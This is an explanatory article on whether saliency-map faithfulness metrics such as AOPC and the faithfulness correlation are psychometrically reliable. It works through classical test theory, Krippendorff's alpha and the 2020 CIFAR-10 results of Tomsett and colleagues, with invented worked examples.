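# Psychometric reliability of saliency faithfulness metrics

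## Saliency maps, the metrics that score them, and what reliability means

A saliency map marks which parts of an image mattered to a neural network's decision about it. The network is an image classifier, which takes in an image's pixels and returns a probability for each of a set of classes, such as "dog" or "truck". For one image and one class, a saliency method gives every pixel a number, called its relevance, and software usually displays the numbers as a heatmap. People use the maps to find out why a classifier went wrong. For example, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, examined a photograph of several sheep in which a widely used classifier had detected a cow. Their map indicated that the classifier recognised only the white sheep and had mistaken the black one for a cow.

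That diagnosis is only as good as the map behind it, and different saliency methods give different maps for the same image and output. Researchers have therefore devised saliency metrics, which score a map's faithfulness (also called "fidelity"), meaning how well the map reflects what the model used. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, found 362 publications that introduce or use automatic metrics for explanations of AI systems, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups.

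The metrics that score saliency maps also need to be checked, but there are no correct scores to compare them against. Psychologists have long had the same problem with tests of intelligence and anxiety, so they developed statistics that assess a test by its consistency. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues applied those statistics to saliency metrics in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) and found the ones they tested unreliable.

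### Where the maps come from

Gradient-based methods compute how steeply the output changes with a small change in a pixel's value. Sensitivity analysis keeps only the size of that slope, while gradient times input multiplies the slope by the pixel's value. Relevance propagation works backwards from the output score, dividing it layer by layer until each pixel has a share. In the best-known version, the shares add up to the score. Perturbation-based methods hide parts of the image and record how the output changes, without using the network's internals. RISE (Petsiuk et al.) does this with many random masks and averages them, giving more weight to masks that left the output high. Class activation maps and their successor, Grad-CAM, combine the feature maps of the network's last convolutional layer into a coarse map and stretch it to the size of the image.

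SHAP, which recurs in the experiments on reliability, spans these families, with one version that perturbs the input and another that passes signals backwards through the network. It approximates Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together.

The families do not all measure the same thing. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) point out in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* that a gradient shows which changes would make an image more or less like a car, not which parts of the image are evidence for a car. Two maps can therefore disagree without either containing a mistake, even if a metric ranks one above the other.

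### Why there is no true map

Petsiuk and colleagues reject checking a saliency map against the object itself, for example against a box that a person has drawn around a car. A classifier may well rely on the road to recognise cars, or on grass to recognise cows, and a map that correctly highlights the road would score badly for missing the box. Samek and colleagues make the same point with a handwritten 3. An outline of the whole digit looks like a sensible map, but a 3 differs from an 8 largely in the strokes missing on the left, so a faithful map may put relevance on that empty space. When a map looks odd, the viewer cannot tell whether the map is wrong or the classifier relies on unexpected features.

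Several authors have proposed axioms that any saliency method should satisfy, but Tomsett and colleagues note that a useless map that gives every pixel the same relevance satisfies a number of them. In early experiments, they also tried to create ground truth by generating images from explicit rules, so that they would know in advance which pixels were relevant. This worked only with very simple models, and the results did not resemble those from more complex models and datasets.

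Perturbation metrics work without a ground-truth map by measuring how the model's output changes when a pixel's information is removed. The output should fall if the pixel mattered and stay the same if it did not. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) calls this a proxy notion of importance. The term "proxy" fits because an image classifier cannot take an input with a pixel missing, so the pixel's value has to be replaced with another.

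What to put there is a real choice. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, consider three substitutes:

- The dataset mean is the simplest, but a pixel that was already close to the mean hardly changes, so its information survives.
- Random values destroy more, at the price of adding sharp speckle that the network never met in training and to which it may respond arbitrarily.
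- Blurring avoids most of the speckle but may leave the information in place.

The replacement can even add evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval patch of image on a plain grey canvas, which a classifier may confidently label a balloon. Any drop in output after a perturbation therefore combines the loss of the pixel's contribution with the response to its replacement, and the metrics below cannot separate the two.

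### AOPC and the faithfulness correlation

Samek and colleagues built their metric on a sequence of perturbations. Sort the pixels by relevance, replace the top one, run the classifier, replace the next one as well, run it again, and so on for $L$ steps. This order is called MoRF, for "most relevant first". If the map is faithful, the output should collapse early. The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, is the average drop:

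$$\mathrm{AOPC}_M=\frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle\sum_{k=1}^{L} f\big(x^{(0)}\big)-f\big(x_M^{(k)}\big)\right\rangle$$

Here $f$ is the classifier's output for the class it predicted, $x^{(0)}$ is the original image, $x_M^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements in order $M$, and the angle brackets denote the average over all images in the dataset. The divisor is $L+1$ because the curve has $L+1$ points, including the starting point, where the drop is zero. The order $M$ can also be LeRF, "least relevant first". In that order, a faithful map should keep the output high for as long as possible, so a *low* AOPC is good under LeRF, whereas a high one is good under MoRF. The unit of perturbation can be larger than a single pixel. Samek and colleagues replaced 100 blocks of 9 × 9 pixels per image with random values, which altered 15.7% of the image's area.

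The faithfulness correlation, F, perturbs one pixel at a time and restores it before moving to the next. For pixel $i$ the drop is $\Delta_i=f(x)-f(x_i)$, where $x_i$ is the image with only that pixel replaced. F is the Pearson correlation between the relevances and the drops, averaged over images:

$$F=\big\langle \mathrm{corr}(R,\Delta)\big\rangle$$

A value of 1 means that drops rise in exact proportion to relevance, 0 means no linear relation, and negative values mean that the map tends to give more relevance to pixels whose removal causes smaller drops. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola introduced this measure alongside a network they designed, in which setting a feature's coefficient to zero really does switch it off. They observed that in an ordinary image classifier one can only simulate removal with black or averaged pixels, so F is less well justified for images. One of several related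 metrics is Sensitivity-n, which removes random sets of $n$ features at once and correlates the drop with their summed relevance. The online catalogue of metrics kept by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, groups the two together.

Both formulas end by averaging over images. Without this step, each formula gives a score for one map of one image, and most of the reliability statistics measure the consistency of these individual scores.

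Petsiuk and colleagues proposed a closely related pair of metrics, deletion and insertion. Deletion perturbs pixels in MoRF order and measures the area under the output curve, so a low score is good. Insertion starts from a blurred image and restores the most relevant pixels first, so a high score is good. Gevaert and colleagues note that insertion and LeRF deletion produce the same images in reverse order when both cover every pixel and use the same substitute.

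### A four-pixel example

In a simple example, a classifier assigns an image of four pixels, A to D, to the correct class with probability 0.90. Each pixel contributes separately, so drops in this probability add up. A saliency method has produced the relevances below.

| Pixel | Relevance | Output with only this pixel replaced | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| B | 3 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
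| C | 2 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| D | 1 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

The map has A and D in the right places and has swapped B and C.

For MoRF, we replace A, then B, then C, then D. The output goes from 0.90 to 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.10. The drops from the starting level are 0.40, 0.50, 0.80 and 0.80. They sum to 2.50, and dividing by $L+1=5$ gives an AOPC of 0.50.

For LeRF, the order is D, C, B, A. The output is successively 0.90, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.10, so the drops are 0.00, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.80. The AOPC is 1.50 / 5 = 0.30.

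To compute F, we first subtract the mean from each column. The relevances (mean 2.5) become 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, and the drops (mean 0.20) become 0.20, −0.10, 0.10 and −0.20. The products of the paired deviations sum to 0.30 − 0.05 − 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.50. The squared deviations sum to 5 for the relevances and 0.10 for the drops, so F is 0.50 / √(5 × 0.10), or about 0.71.

Correcting the map by giving C a relevance of 3 and B a relevance of 2 raises MoRF to 0.54, lowers LeRF to 0.26 and raises F to 0.99, so all three metrics reflect the improvement.

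They stop agreeing once pixels interact. Suppose the classifier is changed so that A and C carry the same evidence, and the output drops by 0.70 only when both are removed. B still contributes 0.10 and D contributes nothing. The two maps are unchanged.

| Classifier | Metric | Original map (A, B, C, D) | Corrected map (A, C, B, D) | Map it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate evidence | AOPC, MoRF | 0.50 | 0.54 | Corrected |
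| | AOPC, LeRF | 0.30 | 0.26 | Corrected |
| | F | 0.71 | 0.99 | Corrected |
| Shared evidence | AOPC, MoRF | 0.34 | 0.46 | Corrected |
| | AOPC, LeRF | 0.18 | 0.20 | Original |
| | F | 0.26 | −0.26 | Original |

F replaces one pixel at a time, so it doesn't detect that A and C matter, because replacing either one has no effect while the other remains. Under the corrected map, MoRF replaces both within two steps, so it detects the collapse early. LeRF scores the corrected map slightly worse because it replaces B, which has a small effect of its own, before C, which has none while A remains.

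It is not obvious which map is right, even though the calculation had no noise and everything about the classifier was known. Shapley values would support the corrected map, because they split the shared 0.70 equally and give A and C 0.35 each, well above B. Defining relevance as "what changes if I alter this pixel and nothing else" would put B on top. Real networks combine pixels in far more complicated ways, so we lack a true map partly because we know too little and partly because relevance has no settled definition.

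### Observed scores, true scores and reliability

Classical test theory, the oldest and simplest account of measurement in psychology, was made for situations like this one. Its central idea goes back to Francis Edgeworth, who suggested in 1888 that the average verdict of competent critics on a student's essay could count as the true verdict, and each critic's departure from it as error. In modern notation,

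$$X=T+E$$

where $X$ is the observed score, $T$ the true score and $E$ the error. The true score is the average that would emerge if one could repeat the same measurement endlessly under the same conditions. Errors then average zero and have no correlation with true scores, so the variances add, and reliability is the share of the observed variance that comes from true scores:

$$\text{reliability}=\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_X^2}=1-\frac{\sigma_E^2}{\sigma_X^2}$$

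The reliability ratio runs from 0, where the scores are all error, to 1, where they contain no error. De la Torre, Sijtsma and Kreitchmann (2026) add in *Revisiting reliability and measurement precision* that it equals the squared correlation between observed and true scores.

Suppose a bathroom scale's repeated readings of the same person have a standard deviation of 1 kg. For a group of adults whose weights have a standard deviation of 12 kg, the scale's reliability is 144 / (144 + 1), or 0.99. For a group of boxers in one weight class, whose weights have a standard deviation of only 1 kg, its reliability falls to 1 / (1 + 1), or 0.50, even though the scale is just as precise. Reliability measures how well an instrument distinguishes the particular things being measured, so even a precise instrument scores badly when those things barely differ. A saliency metric can likewise have low reliability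 when it has to rank several maps of nearly equal quality.

### Reliable and still wrong

If the scale reads exactly 3 kg too high every time, its reliability stays at 0.99, because adding a constant changes no variance. The theory counts the 3 kg as part of the true score, not the error, because they would still be there after endless repetition. "True score" is therefore an unfortunate name for the score an instrument would give on average, and the course text *Classical Test Theory* warns against equating it with the attribute the instrument is supposed to measure.

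An instrument is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure, and consistency cannot establish that. For example, Samek and colleagues recorded the compressed file size of each saliency map as a secondary measure of how cluttered the map was. File size is perfectly repeatable, but it would be a very poor measure of faithfulness, because a map with a single dot in an arbitrary corner would score better than almost any other map.

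In the other direction the link is strict. Let $C$ be the quantity one actually wants, here the real faithfulness of a map, and assume that the error has nothing to do with it. Then

$$\mathrm{corr}(X,C)=\mathrm{corr}(T,C)\times\sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

and since no correlation exceeds 1, the observed score can never correlate with $C$ more strongly than the square root of its reliability. An instrument with a reliability of 0.49 cannot do better than 0.70, and one with 0.09 cannot do better than 0.30, however well chosen the idea behind it. Reliability is therefore necessary for validity without being sufficient. Low reliability counts against a metric whatever real faithfulness turns out to be, whereas high reliability only keeps the metric in the running.

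What makes this useful for saliency maps is that nobody needs to know $T$, let alone $C$, to estimate reliability. Measure the same things twice, with errors of equal size that are independent of each other. The two sets of scores, $T+E_1$ and $T+E_2$, have only $T$ in common, so their covariance is the variance of $T$, and dividing by the observed variance gives

$$\mathrm{corr}(X_1,X_2)=\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_X^2}$$

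which is the reliability again, now computed entirely from observed scores. A simulation in *Classical Test Theory* gives a feel for how closely this works in practice. It draws 2,000 true scores with a standard deviation of 10 and adds two independent errors with a standard deviation of 5, for a theoretical reliability of 100 / 125 = 0.80. The correlation between the two simulated measurements comes out at 0.77.

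The derivation assumes that the errors are independent. Groh (2025), in *On the Unreliability of Test–Retest Reliability*, shows that the correlation overstates reliability if something other than the true score affects both measurements in the same way. This is a concern for saliency metrics because two scores computed with the same grey substitute pixels can share any distortion the grey introduces.

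Much of the evidence on saliency metrics relies on rank correlation, because different metrics use different scales and only the order of their scores is comparable. Spearman's rho is the Pearson correlation computed on ranks instead of raw values. It is 1 when two lists put the same items in the same order, −1 when the orders are opposite, and near 0 when they are unrelated. In the first four-pixel example, the relevances order the pixels A, B, C, D and the drops order them A, C, B, D, so rho is 0.80. Rho compares only two lists at a time, so Tomsett and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement among thousands of rankings, one per image.

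## How a saliency metric is treated as a psychological test

Applying reliability statistics to saliency metrics requires deciding what corresponds to the person, the test and the rater in psychological testing. Tomsett et al. (AAAI 2020) treat the neural network as a person taking a battery of tests. Each saliency method is a test, the saliency metric scores it, and each image is a rater who administers the whole battery.

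Four saliency methods, applied to the network's output for a photograph of a frog, produce four maps, and a metric such as AOPC scores each map. In the analogy, the photograph is an examiner who gives one person four tests and records four marks. A photograph of a truck is another examiner, who gives the same person the same four tests.

The authors took four kinds of reliability from a 1979 review of psychometrics by J. P. Peter, written for marketing researchers, and gave each a meaning for saliency metrics:

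- **Inter-rater reliability** is the agreement between raters. Here it means how far different images yield the same ranking of saliency methods under one metric, and Krippendorff's alpha measures it.
- **Inter-method reliability** is the agreement between different tests. Here it means how far one metric's scores for different saliency methods rise and fall together from image to image. Spearman's rho measures it for each pair of methods.
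- **Internal consistency reliability** is the agreement between different ways of measuring one concept. Here it means how far different metrics agree about the maps of a single saliency method, again measured with Spearman's rho.
- **Test-retest reliability** is the agreement between repeated administrations of a test. The authors left it out because their network and saliency methods are deterministic, although one of their perturbations, replacement with random colours, is not.

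### One table of scores, read in three directions

Every score belongs to one image, one method and one metric, so the scores form a three-way table. The invented example below has four images, three methods and two metrics, and a higher score is better on both metrics.

| Image | MoRF: sensitivity | MoRF: gradient × input | MoRF: SHAP | F: sensitivity | F: gradient × input | F: SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
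| 1 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Mean | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

Inter-rater reliability compares rankings along the rows, within one metric. Under MoRF, SHAP ranks first, gradient × input second and sensitivity last for every image, so alpha is 1. Under F, sensitivity ranks first and SHAP last for images 1 and 2, but the reverse is true for images 3 and 4, so alpha is −0.22, slightly worse than chance.

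Inter-method reliability compares columns within one metric. All three F columns rise steadily from image 1 to image 4, so every pair has a rho of 1. Under MoRF, sensitivity rises while SHAP falls, which gives a rho of −1, and gradient × input has a rho of 0 with both. MoRF therefore has poor inter-method reliability despite its perfect inter-rater reliability, and F has the reverse.

Internal consistency compares the two columns for the same method. Rho between MoRF and F is 1 for sensitivity, 0 for gradient × input and −1 for SHAP, so how well the two metrics agree depends on the method.

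Papers usually publish the bottom row, which shows none of this. Both metrics rank the methods in the same order on average, even though the order reverses for half of the images under F.

Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, used part of this scheme to check their own metrics and linked two of the coefficients to practical uses. Choosing a saliency method for future images requires inter-rater reliability, because a ranking that holds for most test images will probably hold for new ones. Inter-method reliability is needed to find the images or classes that are hard for the network, because the same images should stand out whichever saliency method produced the maps.

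### The 2020 experiment

Tomsett and colleagues filled in such a table for a single network. They trained a small convolutional neural network (CNN), the standard type for images, on CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes. The network had three blocks of two convolutional layers, and they set its bias terms (constants added within each layer) to zero because these complicate relevance propagation. They scored saliency maps for all 10,000 test images, 86% of which the network classified correctly.

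They compared four saliency methods: sensitivity analysis, gradient × input, SHAP and deep Taylor decomposition, a form of relevance propagation that never assigns negative relevance. They used only one model and a few well-known methods so that they could study the metrics in depth without differences between models and datasets affecting the results.

For AOPC, they replaced up to 100 pixels, just under 10% of a CIFAR-10 image, in both MoRF and LeRF order, and computed alpha after 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 replacements. They replaced pixels one at a time rather than in larger blocks, because choosing a block size assumes something about the size of the features that matter. They ran each metric with two substitutes, the dataset mean and random colours, which makes 22 versions of the metrics if each stopping point is counted separately.

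Computing F on all 1,024 pixels of an image, replacing each in turn, would have taken too much computation, so they drew 100 pixel positions at random and used the same positions in every image. A weak correlation estimated from 100 pixels has a standard error of about 0.1, and the average F was close to zero for every method, so some of the inconsistency they found in F may come from the choice of pixels rather than the metric itself.

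The comparison also included a baseline, Sobel edge detection, a standard filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. The filter uses only the image, so its map is the same for any network, yet it looks much like the maps from several saliency methods. A metric that gives these edge maps high scores is probably measuring something other than faithfulness.

Including the edge detection baseline also changes the coefficients, because reliability depends on how widely the things being measured differ, as in the bathroom scale example. In the invented table, suppose that edge detection scores 0.00 under F on every image. It then ranks last on all four images, and alpha rises from −0.22 to 0.50, although the rankings of the three real methods are exactly as inconsistent as before. Tomsett and colleagues report alpha with and without edge detection, and the figure without it is the relevant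 one for choosing between real methods. The baseline lowers inter-method reliability, which is an average correlation, because its scores are unlikely to rise and fall with those of maps that depend on the network.

The authors present their results as an illustration that saliency metrics can be unreliable, not as a general statement about the metrics, and they advise users to run the same checks on their own model and data. *Inconsistency in Explanation Metrics*, from DAIS, the US–UK defence research programme behind the work, goes further and describes current metrics as "highly unreliable", while classing the evidence as "initial experiments". The results come from one small network and one set of tiny photographs, so they support only the authors' more modest claim.

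### A good method and a good map

Averaging a metric over a dataset estimates the overall fidelity of a saliency method's maps. A doctor looking at the heatmap for one patient's scan needs to know the fidelity of that particular map. Tomsett and colleagues argue that people often care about the fidelity of single maps rather than the average, especially if they intend to act on individual outputs, so they tested the reliability of scores for single maps.

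It is also their main reason for excluding ROAR ("remove and retrain"), a metric that Sara Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019. ROAR computes a saliency map for every training image, replaces the most relevant pixels, and trains a new network with the same structure and starting weights on the altered images. If the maps identified the right pixels, the new network should be much less accurate than the original. This produces one accuracy figure per saliency method and no scores for individual images, so ROAR would fill only the bottom row of the table above, leaving no rankings to compare between images. Retraining after every round of removal also takes a lot of computation.

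### What the coefficients measure

Tomsett and colleagues call their analogy imperfect but useful for selecting statistics. Its most basic difficulty is that it has only one person, the network. Traub and Rowley (1991), in *Understanding Reliability*, stress that reliability is a property of a set of scores from a particular group, not of a test. If the network were really the thing being measured, there would be no variance between persons, so true-score variance and reliability would both be zero.

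The coefficients must therefore distinguish something else. In generalizability theory, an extension of classical test theory that separates several sources of error, the things one wants to tell apart are the "objects of measurement", and the conditions that vary between measurements, such as raters or exam questions, are "facets". The objects need not be people. In an example from *A taxonomy of reliability indices for cluster‐level constructs*, they are schools, which teachers rate on a questionnaire.

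Seen this way, each coefficient has a different object:

| Coefficient | Usual meaning in testing | What it distinguishes here | What serves as the repeated measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inter-rater | Raters score the same performance | Saliency methods | Images |
| Inter-method | Different tests assess the same people | Images | Saliency methods |
| Internal consistency | Parts of one test agree | One method's maps, one per image | Metrics |

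This is acceptable, because the right estimate of reliability depends on which sources of variance one considers relevant (Cortina, 1993). But it means that AOPC does not have just one reliability, and a low value in one row of this table need not imply a low value in another.

The inter-rater results are also limited by the number of objects being rated. These are saliency methods, and the experiment had four of them, or five with edge detection. Ten thousand images are enough to measure very precisely how consistently a metric ranks those four, but another four might give a quite different alpha. Traub and Rowley's account of estimating reliability assumes a large sample of examinees, and the saliency methods, which take the place of examinees here, are too few to meet that assumption.

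### Images as raters or as exam questions

Raters normally judge the same thing. The National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) describes two raters who watch and score each examinee's performance on a job test, and Conjointly's *Research Methods Knowledge Base* defines inter-rater reliability in terms of estimates of "the same phenomenon". If two such raters disagree, at least one has made an error, because both scored the same performance.

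SHAP produces a different map for each image, and its map for the frog can be faithful while its map for the truck is not. An image is in this respect more like an exam question than an examiner, because two images do not give two judgements of the same map.

Tomsett and colleagues recognise that some images may be harder for a saliency method than others, so they compare rankings within each image instead of raw scores. Ranking removes the effect of any difficulty that affects all methods equally, but not an image's tendency to suit one method more than another, just as an essay topic may suit one student more than another.

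How much this matters depends on the purpose, as an example from Brennan (1992), in *Generalizability Theory*, shows. In a hypothetical writing assessment, every person answers several essay prompts and every rater marks every essay. Brennan splits the variance of a single mark into components:

- 0.25 comes from overall differences between persons.
- 0.15 comes from prompts that put the persons in a different order.
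- 0.04 comes from raters who put them in a different order.
- 0.12 is a remainder that combines the three-way interaction with all other error.

Differences in average prompt difficulty and average rater severity add a little more, but do not change the persons' ranking.

The same marks give different coefficients depending on what they are used to measure. If the aim is to measure writing ability in general, changes in the writers' ranking from prompt to prompt count as error, and the coefficient for one essay marked by one rater is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.15 + 0.04 + 0.12), or 0.45. If the aim is to find out who writes best on this particular prompt, the 0.15 from those changes counts as true differences between writers, and the coefficient rises to 0.40 / 0.56, or 0.71.

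The same holds for saliency metrics. For someone choosing one method to use on all future images, any change in the methods' ranking from image to image is a problem, whether or not it is real, so a low alpha is a bad sign. But a good metric should detect real changes in ranking if the aim is to find the best map of one image. Alpha is therefore better justified as a check on the choice of a method than as a check on the scores of single maps, although Tomsett and colleagues emphasise the latter.

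The table also cannot show how much of the reordering comes from true differences between maps and how much from errors in scoring them, because it has only one score for each combination of image, method and metric. Separating the two would require scoring the same map several times under slightly different conditions, for example with new draws of the random colours.

Other machine learning research has treated images as questions from the start. *β³-IRT* (2019) and *Enhancing Classifier Evaluation* (2025) both use item response theory, which models a person's answer to a question in terms of the person's ability and the question's difficulty. Here, the classifiers are the "persons" and the examples in a dataset are the questions. Both papers assess how well classifiers classify, not how faithful their saliency maps are, but they test many classifiers, so there is real variance between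 the "persons".

Fresz and colleagues also treat images as raters, but they assign the scoring to the saliency methods, whereas Tomsett and colleagues assign it to the metric. Both groups compute alpha in the same way, so the choice of labels affects only how a low alpha is interpreted. Inconsistent raters suggest a faulty procedure, but an exam on which different students do well on different questions may just cover varied material.

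### Agreement between metrics is not quite internal consistency

In test theory, internal consistency concerns the parts of one test. Traub and Rowley describe its usual statistic, coefficient alpha (not the same as Krippendorff's alpha), as treating the separate questions on a test as repeated measurements. MoRF and F, however, are two separate tests, each with its own procedure, that are supposed to measure the same thing.

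Parallel forms are a closer match. These are two versions of a test, built so that it should not matter which one a student takes. In Traub and Rowley's example, 199 pupils took two 30-question mathematics tests designed to be equivalent. Their scores correlated at 0.63, which serves as an estimate of reliability. The estimate depends on the two tests having the same true scores, or at least linearly related ones, a condition that MoRF and F were not designed to meet.

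Without it, a low correlation is ambiguous, because both metrics may be noisy or each may be precisely measuring something different. The earlier four-pixel classifier with shared evidence was an example of the second case, since MoRF favoured the corrected map and F the original although nothing in the calculation was random. Psychologists would normally treat agreement between instruments of different designs as a matter of convergent validity, which concerns whether they measure the same attribute. A low correlation between MoRF and F is evidence that they do not both measure faithfulness, but it does not show that either gives erratic scores.

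A truer test of internal consistency would use a single metric. For F, one could split the 100 sampled pixels into two random halves, compute F on each half, and correlate the results across images. AOPC is harder to split because every step keeps the replacements made in earlier steps. Scores from odd and even steps would therefore share most of their errors, which would inflate their correlation. In the 2020 data, the closest match to parallel forms is the pair of MoRF scores with mean and random-colour replacement. Both alter the same pixels in the same order and differ only in the replacement values.

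## Agreement between images on which saliency method is best

To measure inter-rater reliability, the agreement between images on the order of the saliency methods, Tomsett and colleagues use Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

The numerator, $D_o$, is the disagreement observed between the images' rankings, while $D_e$ is how much they would differ if the ranks had nothing to do with the methods. Alpha is 1 when there is no disagreement and 0 when $D_o$ equals $D_e$.

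Klaus Krippendorff developed alpha for content analysis, in which several people code the same texts, for example by rating the tone of newspaper articles. In *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (2011), he lists "measuring instruments" alongside judges and annotators as things whose agreement alpha can measure, so the coders need not be human.

### Computing alpha on rankings

In content analysis, each coder gives each unit a value. With articles rated for tone, the articles are the units, the readers are the coders and the ratings are the values. For saliency metrics, the methods are the units, the images are the coders and the ranks are the values. Suppose that three images rank three methods under some metric, with 1 for the best:

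| | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Image 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Image 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

$D_o$ is the squared difference between a method's ranks on two images, averaged over all pairs of images and then over the methods. Method A has ranks 1, 1 and 2, so its squared differences for the three pairs are 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.667. Method B's average is also 0.667, and method C's is 0 because it ranks third on every image. The mean of these three averages is $D_o$ = 0.444.

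To find $D_e$, put all nine ranks in a bag, regardless of which method or image they came from, and average the squared difference over every pair that one could draw. There are 36 such pairs, of which 9 have equal ranks, 18 have ranks one apart and 9 have ranks two apart:

$$D_e=\frac{9\times 0+18\times 1+9\times 4}{36}=1.5$$

Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.444 / 1.5, or 0.70. Krippendorff arranges the same counts in a coincidence matrix, which also allows for missing values, but the result is the same.

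Squaring the difference between ranks is one of several ways to weight disagreements. Krippendorff's nominal version counts every mismatch equally, so confusing first place with second counts as much as confusing first with third, and it would give this example an alpha of only 0.41. The ordinal version, which is meant for ranks, weights a disagreement by how many values in the data lie between the two ranks. In a complete ranking without ties, every rank occurs equally often, so the ordinal weights are proportional to the squared differences used above and give the same alpha.

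The choice between ordinal and nominal alpha can greatly change the result on real data. In an example from *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007), five people rated 40 newspaper articles on how likely the coverage made a candidate's victory seem. Ordinal alpha was 0.76 and nominal alpha was 0.48, because most disagreements were only one step apart on the scale. Gevaert and colleagues state that they treat ranks as ordinal. Tomsett and colleagues do not say which version they used, but ordinal alpha is the natural choice for the rankings they compared.

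### Alpha is almost an average correlation

Hayes and Krippendorff note that with two observers and no ties, the ordinal alpha is the same as Spearman's rho. Something similar holds for any number of images. Let $m$ be the number of methods, $N$ the number of images and $n=Nm$ the total number of ranks. For two images $i$ and $j$, the usual formula for Spearman's rho, rearranged, gives the sum of squared rank differences over the methods:

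$$\sum d^2=\frac{m(m^2-1)}{6}\,(1-\rho_{ij})$$

Dividing by $m$ and averaging over all pairs of images gives the observed disagreement, where $r$ is the mean of the pairwise correlations:

$$D_o=\frac{m^2-1}{6}\,(1-r)$$

The bag used for $D_e$ contains each rank from 1 to $m$ exactly $N$ times, so chance disagreement does not depend on the scores at all:

$$D_e=\frac{m^2-1}{6}\cdot\frac{n}{n-1}$$

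The common factor cancels, leaving

$$\alpha=1-(1-r)\,\frac{n-1}{n}$$

In the example above, images 1 and 2 have a correlation of 1, and each has a correlation of 0.5 with image 3. The mean correlation is 0.667, and 1 − 0.333 × 8/9 is again 0.70. The correction matters only for very small tables. With four methods and 10,000 images, $n$ is 40,000, and alpha exceeds $r$ by less than 0.00003. Alpha is then practically equal to the expected rank correlation between two randomly chosen images.

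The definition of reliability as the share of observed variance that comes from true scores also applies to $r$. If a method's "true score" is its average rank over all images, then with many images $r$ is the variance between the methods' average ranks divided by the total variance of the ranks, a ratio known as Kendall's W. For four methods the ranks are always 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the total variance is 1.25. With an alpha of 1 the average ranks are also 1, 2, 3 and 4, and as alpha falls they move towards 2.5. If they are evenly spaced, an alpha of 0.37 means average ranks of about 1.6, 2.2, 2.8 and 3.4, and an alpha of 0.04 means 2.2, 2.4, 2.6 and 2.8.

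### What a given value looks like

Alpha is easiest to interpret when there are only two methods. If a proportion $p$ of a large set of images favours one of them, two random images agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, and alpha comes to $(2p-1)^2$. Some values that recur below correspond to the following splits:

| Alpha | Images that favour the same method, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0.04 | 60 |
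| 0.13 | 68 |
| 0.37 | 80 |
| 0.48 | 85 |
| 0.65 | 90 |
| 0.80 | 95 |

With two methods, an alpha of 0.37 is equivalent to an 80:20 split between images on which method is better, although it sounds worse. With more than two methods, alpha combines all the pairs, and the order of one pair may be much more stable across images than the order of another.

Near-ties between methods lower alpha only modestly, because swapping neighbouring ranks adds little to the squared differences. If two of four methods always take the top two places and the other two always take the bottom two, but the order within each pair is random, alpha is still 0.80. A value of 0.37 therefore means that the images disagree about more than the order of nearly equal methods.

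An alpha near zero can come from scores that are pure noise, or from a test set in which half of the images rank the methods 1, 2, 3, 4 and the other half rank them 4, 3, 2, 1. In the second case, about half of the pairwise correlations are 1 and the rest are −1, so their mean is close to zero. Tomsett and colleagues give the standard reading of a negative alpha as systematic disagreement, but with many images alpha cannot reveal this kind of split, because the mean correlation among $N$ rankings cannot fall below $-1/(N-1)$, which is −0.0001 for 10,000 images. The alpha of −0.22 in the earlier invented example was possible only because there were just four images.

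### The 2020 results

Tomsett and colleagues report an alpha for each version of their metrics, and the preprint and the published version give identical figures.

| Metric | Pixels replaced | Four methods, dataset mean | Four methods, random colours | With edge detection, dataset mean | With edge detection, random colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 100, one at a time | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
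| AOPC, MoRF | 20 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| | 40 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| | 60 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| | 80 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| | 100 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| AOPC, LeRF | 20 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| | 40 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| | 60 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| | 80 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| | 100 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Agreement between images ranges from 0.04 to 0.48, and the highest value for the four real saliency methods alone is 0.37. Tomsett and colleagues conclude that the metrics will not rank saliency maps consistently on new test images.

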